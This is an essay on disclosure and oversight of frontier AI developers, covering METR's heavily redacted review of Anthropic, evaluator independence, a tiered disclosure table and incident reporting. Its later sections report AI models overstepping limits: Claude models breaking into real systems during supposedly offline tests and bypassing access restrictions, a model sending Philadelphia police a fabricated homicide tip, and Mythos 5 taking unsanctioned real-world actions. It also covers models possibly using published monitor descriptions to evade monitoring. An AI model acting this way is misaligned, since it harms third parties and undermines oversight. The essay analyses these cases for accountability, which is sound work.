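METR had much less freedom when it studied how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for 11 weeks from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice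 the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. For this report it could redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the categories of redaction it announced in October. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

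The two METR reports differ so much mainly because of their subjects. An evaluator can usually explain whether a model tried to deceive its developer without revealing how the developer built it, but the speed of a company's research and the reasons for it are themselves commercial secrets. Evaluators will therefore probably publish the least about automated research, which Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the area outsiders know least about.

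Even so, METR told the public something that Anthropic had not. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how close the estimate was to double.

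That line mattered for another of METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Who checks the redactions?

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy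 by 11 December.

Anthropic has a case, because every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak and a committee of politicians is unlikely to guard a document as closely as METR does. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the people evaluating a model see its outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. But Byrne's request shows a problem with the middle tier. Anthropic decided which outsiders were trustworthy enough to see the evidence, and an elected committee that wants to check their conclusions has to ask the company they were evaluating for access.

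Confidentiality also has the less obvious drawback of restricting what evaluators' staff can say in public. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information to comment on developers, and to avoid sweeping statements such as that no developer is close to having a particular ability, except in official communications. This is sensible, because such a statement could indirectly reveal a secret. But as evaluators hire more of the leading experts, fewer of the people who understand these models will be free to discuss them in public.

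A company could reduce the suspicion by committing to a redaction policy before it knows what the evaluators will find. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that developers publish their redaction policy. Someone outside the company would then need to check the redactions against it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the organisation under assessment, so a public supervisor would be a better recipient. New York's new office might be able to require unredacted copies under its power to make reporting rules, and its staff could read the most sensitive passages at the developer's premises.

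### When the evaluator needs the company's goodwill

Critics' main objection to embedded evaluators is that the company can get rid of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside.

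In other industries, who pays for an assessment has affected the result. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge investors for their ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged borrowers. Once Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

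*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that reduced this kind of bias. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

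METR has dealt with the problem of payment by relying mainly on donations, taking no money from AI companies and refusing gifts from employees of frontier developers, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. But the Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors and who checked their work as well as who paid them, so it does not show that removing company payment is enough on its own. An evaluator whose research depends on seeing unreleased models still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that own them. If several organisations want the same access, a company can pick the most agreeable one.

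Readers therefore have less reason to trust a low-risk verdict than a high-risk one if the evaluator may be deferential. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. A candid evaluator is right nine times in ten about either kind of model, so if it reports low risk, the reader can be 90% sure. A deferential evaluator is also right nine times in ten about low-risk models, but it reports high risk for only four in ten high-risk models. If it reports low risk, the reader can be only 60% sure, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If it reports high risk, the reader can be 80% sure, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

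Even someone who shares Gyges' suspicions should take METR seriously when it criticises Anthropic, as it did over the February and August risk reports. The credibility of its reassurances depends much more on its independence. An evaluator could also build credibility with small criticisms and then keep quiet about a large one, and outsiders can't rule that out while most of the evidence is redacted.

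Replacing METR with government officials would not automatically solve the problem. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, but Carmen Segarra's recordings suggest that some of them deferred to Goldman Sachs. Such a right would still remove one reason for deference, because the company could not respond to criticism by ending the visit. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would give independent organisations a legal role, but their independence would depend heavily on who chose them for each developer.

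The Gujarat design suggests that a public body should choose evaluators at random from a list of qualified organisations and pay them from a levy on all developers. Enough qualified organisations will be hard to find. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. An unqualified evaluator chosen at random could do worse than a capable one that the company picked. The public body might have only three or four names on its list at first, but even then a company could not drop an evaluator that had criticised it.

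Repeating some of the work is more practical in the short term. OpenAI's four assessors mostly assess different subjects, so none is well placed to notice if another has been too lenient. If two of them separately assessed the same part of a training run, each would know that the other might find what it had missed or left out. This would cost more and let more people see sensitive material, but a second team could limit both by checking only a random sample.

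Evaluators also need a rule for what to do when a company refuses to show them something. If they fill the gap with their best estimate, a company whose evidence is worse than they expect benefits from hiding it. If they assume the worst, companies have a reason to cooperate, but the verdict is no longer the evaluators' best estimate, and a company can dismiss it as uninformed. Evaluators should probably publish their best estimate with a list of the refusals. Transluce plans to do most of this, reporting what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A law could go further and require a developer to explain each refusal to a supervisor that can overrule it.

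Some evaluators should be able to test models without an invitation. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith. These researchers cannot see internal models, but they can publish without permission and check whether released models behave as the embedded evaluators described. Transluce accepts that its work inside OpenAI cannot replace this kind of public scrutiny.

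## Which information about a model belongs in which tier?

An embedded evaluator can read far more than it can publish, so someone still has to decide, item by item, who else should see what. Four questions settle most cases:

- Who can act on the information?
- What harm would it add if it spread, beyond what people can already do?
- How quickly would that harm fade?
- Would a summary keep the part that matters for safety?

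Sharing a secret with people who cannot use it adds a risk of leaks without improving safety, so it matters who can act on the information. For example, an emergency agency with no machine-learning engineers has little use for a description of a model's architecture.

A developer that wants to withhold information should have to name the harm that publishing it would add, and should publish if it can't. If the harm will fade, it should withhold the information only until a fixed date or event, such as the repair of a weakness. If the harm will last but a summary keeps what matters, the developer can publish the summary and the supervisor can check it against the original. A few items stay dangerous and lose their meaning in a summary, so vetted outsiders have to read the originals and publish their own conclusions.

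The table shows where this leads. Vetted outsiders and the supervisor also get whatever the public gets.

| Item | Public | Vetted outsiders | Supervisor | When more can become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, unless the developer releases an open model | Use of the model, without a copy | Use of the model, without a copy | Hardly ever |
| Architecture and training methods | Whether people can read the model's reasoning, and whether training may have distorted it | Whatever their assessment requires | Everything, on request | Once competitors have caught up |
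| Training compute | A rough range | Exact figures, if relevant | Exact figures, before release | Some months after release |
| Training data | Main sources, and any dangerous subjects left out | Details relevant to a test | Details, including biological data | Rarely, for dangerous data |
| Dangerous-capability results | Conclusion, score, margin of error, test conditions and threshold | Full method, prompts and a sample of answers | The same, with the most dangerous parts read on site | After repair for weaknesses, never for answers that help with weapons |
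| Safeguards | General types and overall test results | Access for testing them | Known weaknesses, read on site | After repair |
| Reasoning records and interpretability findings | Findings and a few harmless examples | Full records, with the right to choose samples | Full records, on request | When newer models make copying pointless |
| Internal deployment and automated research | Kinds of work, and how much of it people check | Evidence on how far AI speeds up research | Detailed figures every quarter and after major changes | After about a year |
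| Incidents | What happened, when and why | Records of the incident | A report within days | Technical details after repair |
| Governance | Nearly everything | Interviews and internal records | Board minutes and decisions | Personal and security details stay private |

### Weights, training and data

A closed model's weights don't need to go to regulators or the public, since testers can run the model without holding a copy. A developer that publishes weights, as Meta has done with some of its models, cannot take them back. It should therefore publish the results of its dangerous-capability tests some weeks earlier, so that outsiders can object before the weights are released.

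Training methods mainly interest competitors, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for sorting information by recipient, would give details of a model's development only to governments. But some facts about training should be public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of human language as a higher risk, because misalignment is harder to rule out. It also cites at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought, which may make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Disclosing this gives competitors almost nothing to copy, and anyone who treats the reasoning as evidence needs to know about it.

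Exact figures for computing power help a supervisor forecast what a model will be able to do, so the supervisor should have them before release. Publishing them is more disputed. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed it had shifted a lot of computing power to internal work, its competitors might feel pressed to speed up their own research. They suggest publishing normalised figures, for example that internal use had grown 2.5 times, without the amounts. That would hide the developer's budget but still reveal the growth, which is what would alarm a competitor. Delaying publication by some months would probably work better. Charnock and colleagues would keep the figures most likely to fuel a race in private reports.

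The proposals mostly agree about dangerous training data. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would keep private the specific data that makes a model better at biology, but notes that developers may want to disclose what they have excluded, such as virology. That disclosure would be of little use to an attacker, and it would let biologists ask whether the exclusion worked.

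### Safeguards and reasoning records

It helps to separate safeguards that shape a model's behaviour from those that catch violations. Charnock and colleagues think that describing alignment training will rarely expose a weakness, but that describing a particular monitoring system might. Developers can therefore tell the public which general types of safeguard they use, how hard testers tried to defeat them and how often the testers succeeded. The supervisor and a few testers need the remaining details.

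Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read what they report. This risk has no counterpart in banking. A published description of a monitor could end up in training data, and a later model might use it to avoid the monitor. Redacting the public version addresses only part of the risk, since models that work inside a company may be able to open its internal documents. The developer would also need to keep such files away from its own models.

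Full reasoning records are the best example of information that can lose its value when summarized. Suppose a model is told that everything in a test is simulated, then breaks into a real computer system during the test. The incident is much more worrying if the model did not believe what it was told. Two careful readers of the same record may disagree about whether it did, but a developer's summary gives only the developer's interpretation.

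Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic released the transcript of one case so that others could build on its analysis. It had found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August 2026, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, and found the fourth case in the missing set.

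Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review by an AI model, and found nothing else as serious. No team of evaluators could read them all. One person reading a flagged transcript every minute, without sleeping, would need more than 17 years to read just the flagged ones. Vetted outsiders therefore need to be able to search the records with their own tools and pick their own random samples, because they would learn mostly what the company already knows if it picked the samples for them.

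Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, raises a similar problem because outsiders can't repeat the analysis on a closed model without access to its internals. A developer's published finding, such as signs that a model was representing its own answer as deceptive, deserves limited weight until someone outside the company has checked it.

### Internal use and governance

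Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally, and pick out four that they think bring large benefits at little cost:

- What concerning behaviour does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to them?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

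The last of these is probably the most useful to the public. If the proportion fell from 80% to 10% in a year, people would learn that human oversight was shrinking, but competitors would learn little about how to build a better model. Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep most figures on automated research confidential, but its reasons apply more to productivity figures than to oversight figures.

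Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, organise reports around whether a model has the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause harm. They expect that arguments that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. They ask the same three questions about employees, but would put the answers in a confidential annex for the regulator, because a description of how a company vets and watches its staff could help a malicious insider. The evidence about the models is more suitable for a public summary.

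When a regulator receives information matters as much as what it receives. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A regulator that relied on quarterly reports might have learned of it from the announcement. Delaney and colleagues would require a full update within 14 days whenever a new model undermines the previous argument that internal use is safe. If the 14 days had started on the first day of internal use, the regulator would have had the update by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement.

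Governance information includes who can stop a release, who can use unreleased models and how employees raise concerns. Attackers can do little with most of it, while employees, investors and legislators can act on it, so nearly all of it should be public. The main objection, from Charnock and colleagues, is that a company may examine itself less closely if it has to publish whatever it finds. That could justify giving a company time to correct a fault privately, like the 12 months American audit firms get, but not permanent secrecy.

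### Where the proposals disagree

Kolt and colleagues would send information about risks and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts, and information about development to governments alone, with no separate tier for the public. By contrast, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) criticises voluntary commitments and recent laws for increasingly favouring private disclosure, which it argues cannot create trust by itself.

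The proposals also differ on how much developers should tell one another. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, a developer would receive safety information only if it contributed some. This would discourage free-riding and could alert a company when a thief had just attacked its competitor. No present law guarantees such a warning. But their cybersecurity appendix would share too much with competitors. Under it, only governments would receive a developer's list of known software weaknesses, but competitors would also receive the results of penetration tests, which can reveal the same weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. Warning other developers about the method of attack would give them most of the benefit without detailing anyone's defences.

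The Frontier Model Forum's middle tier, "trusted networks", is also large. It can include government agencies, researchers, other developers, important suppliers and organisations that arrange the sharing. To limit leaks, a developer should choose only a few of these recipients for each item.

Perhaps the most important disagreement is about who decides which information belongs in which tier. Charnock and colleagues accept that, until the risks of disclosure are clearer, developers will choose what to publish and what to report privately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, would instead require every decision to withhold information to go through a review committee. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep manufacturing processes secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects.

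Some of these proposals come from people with ties to developers. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were also based. The Forum's brief reflects the preliminary thinking of its member companies. Charnock and colleagues work at MATS, a research programme, and neither they nor Navaie and Delaney's team list a developer as an employer. The Forum's brief still makes 11 of its 18 items public by default, so these ties do not neatly predict what a proposal recommends.

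### One biological evaluation in five parts

Suppose a developer tests whether a model helps biologists carry out a difficult laboratory procedure, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Of 40 biologists who have the model, 24 succeed, compared with 14 of 40 who have only the internet. The developer had decided beforehand that an improvement of 20 percentage points would count as dangerous.

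The conclusion that the model gives dangerous help should be public. But an attacker could use it to choose which model to try, so if the model is already on sale with a weak filter, the developer should repair the filter or restrict access before announcing the result. The Forum's brief similarly says that developers should not disclose an exploitable weakness until they have fixed it.

The score should be public too, with the number of participants. The success rates are 60% and 35%, an improvement of 25 points. But with only 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points to 46. The true improvement could be well below the threshold or more than twice the threshold. A reader told only that the model was "above the threshold" would not know how uncertain the result is, and publishing the margin of error does not help an attacker.

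The basic method can be public as well, including how experienced the biologists were and how the testers judged success. The Forum would normally share the detailed design of such a study only within trusted networks. Its experts could not agree whether to publish how testers had enhanced the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it extra tools. Many wanted this published, and the brief suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent as a compromise. That seems reasonable, because a model that needed two hours of expert work to become dangerous is a different problem from one that needed 1,000 hours.

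The developer can publish one or two harmless prompts as examples, and vetted biologists can inspect the rest in private, as with any secret test.

The model's answers need the most protection, more than the prompts, because a correct explanation of something dangerous stays correct after the developer repairs the filter. The answers in this test are harmless because the procedure is a stand-in, but if a test used the real procedure, a few vetted biologists should grade the answers at the developer's premises. The EU's AI Office receives sample answers under the Code, and it would be safer for its staff to read dangerous ones there too.

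The Forum would let the amount of detail depend on the result. It says that if a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the public is relying on that claim and the details are less likely to be harmful. Adjusting the detail in this way makes sense for prompts and answers but much less sense for the score, because people need the evidence more when the danger is greater. Withholding the score also wouldn't hide much, since readers would soon take a lack of detail as a sign of bad news.

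### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

During an Anthropic test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved homicide. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators.

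Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the company told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed the incident. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so a 24-hour deadline would have saved only about eight days. An automatic alert whenever a model submitted a form on a real website could have saved more than two months.

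Anthropic should still have told the police on 28 September. Only they could find the tip in their records, check whether a detective had acted on it and decide whether to tell the victim's family. They didn't need to know why the model had sent it, so Anthropic had no reason to finish its analysis first. A detective who received the tip might have spent those nine days looking for a witness who did not exist.

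A supervisor should have heard about the incident within a few days, because it could then have asked other developers whether their tests allowed the same thing. The incident almost certainly fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, so no state agency was entitled to a report. Anthropic says it briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies.

The public could have learned about the tip as soon as the police had checked their records, probably within a week. The details of the homicide case were a matter for the police and the family, but nothing about the model's behaviour needed to be secret. Anyone can fill in a tip form, so attackers learned no new method from the news.

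Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did not name the police or any other organisation involved, because names could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and the organisations had asked not to be named. It says that it left out other details too. The report also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Security is a good reason to withhold the name of the server's owner until the flaw is fixed, but a poor reason to withhold the name of a police force with a public form. The police identified themselves the same day anyway. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the incident, since the police had not noticed the tip and might never have.

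### What developers publish now

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, and says it is trying to publish separate reports on its models' behaviour more often. It also reports on people who misuse its models. In September 2026, it described cases from December 2025 to August 2026, using code names for the groups responsible (Anthropic, 2026). This is a sensible use of a summary because other companies can look out for the same methods without Anthropic publicly naming suspects.

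Companies have revealed less about internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI said researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training of later versions, and that Anthropic said staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of that model's development. Readers learn from these statements that models help build their successors, but not how often a person checks the work.

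Sometimes a government tester publishes before the developer does. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. The public had the basic facts 11 weeks before the developer's full explanation because the institute had run the tests and could publish what it saw.

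*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by the research centre Stanford CRFM, is the broadest comparison of companies, but it is now a year old. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in December 2025. The average score was 40, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney among the lowest, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average in the 2024 edition was 58, but the drop does not prove that companies had become that much more secretive, because the researchers had added companies, changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy.

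The scores may also reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled those on Anthropic, xAI and four others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index covered models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it does not measure how well companies have reported on their 2026 models. Because it measures how much a company discloses, a company could also score well while leaving out the most important fact.

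### Security or embarrassment?

Developers have real commercial reasons for secrecy. One is the risk of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Full reasoning records are especially useful for this because they show how the model reached its answers, and developers often give customers only a summary of them. But distillation usually takes many examples. Publishing a million reasoning records could help a competitor a lot, while publishing the ten that best show a model misbehaving would hardly help at all. The risk of distillation therefore justifies limiting how many records a developer publishes, but it doesn't justify withholding the few that show the worst behavior.

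Protection against copying can also harm safety. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. The gap between internal and public models would then grow, and outsiders would know least about the most capable models.

Potentially embarrassing information is harder to deal with because a company's wish to avoid embarrassment is easily mistaken for a security concern. Kolt and colleagues would protect companies' reputations by removing their names from some reports to other developers and experts, though governments would still see the names. They concede that readers may be able to guess which company it is, which is likely when only a handful of companies build such models. Anonymity also removes much of the pressure to improve. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could agree to keep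 embarrassing reviews confidential so that companies welcome closer scrutiny. That may be reasonable for an early, informal review, but if it became normal, the public would mainly see favorable reviews.

One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the developer would have withheld the same kind of information if the result had been good. A company that would publish its filter's success rate at 99% but withholds it as sensitive at 60% is probably protecting its reputation, at least once it has repaired the filter. The comparison doesn't always work, because some results are dangerous to publish only when they are bad. The Forum marks 8 of its 18 items as ones that may change tier depending on the result. A developer should therefore write down before the test which results would move an item, and for how long.

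Somebody also has to check that decisions to withhold information follow the rules. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that a committee sign a form for each restriction, stating who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of the people who signed. Anyone could challenge an entry, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new to the case.

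The log would show if a developer kept postponing its own deadlines. The committee's weakness is that it includes the lead researcher on the study, and a company can sometimes use its own safety team in place of an outside specialist. Claims about serious risks, however, always need a named external reviewer, and for frontier models the supervisor should choose that reviewer. The supervisor could also compare the logs of several companies. If four developers publish their results on a test and a fifth withholds them on security grounds, the supervisor can ask why the fifth company's results are more dangerous.
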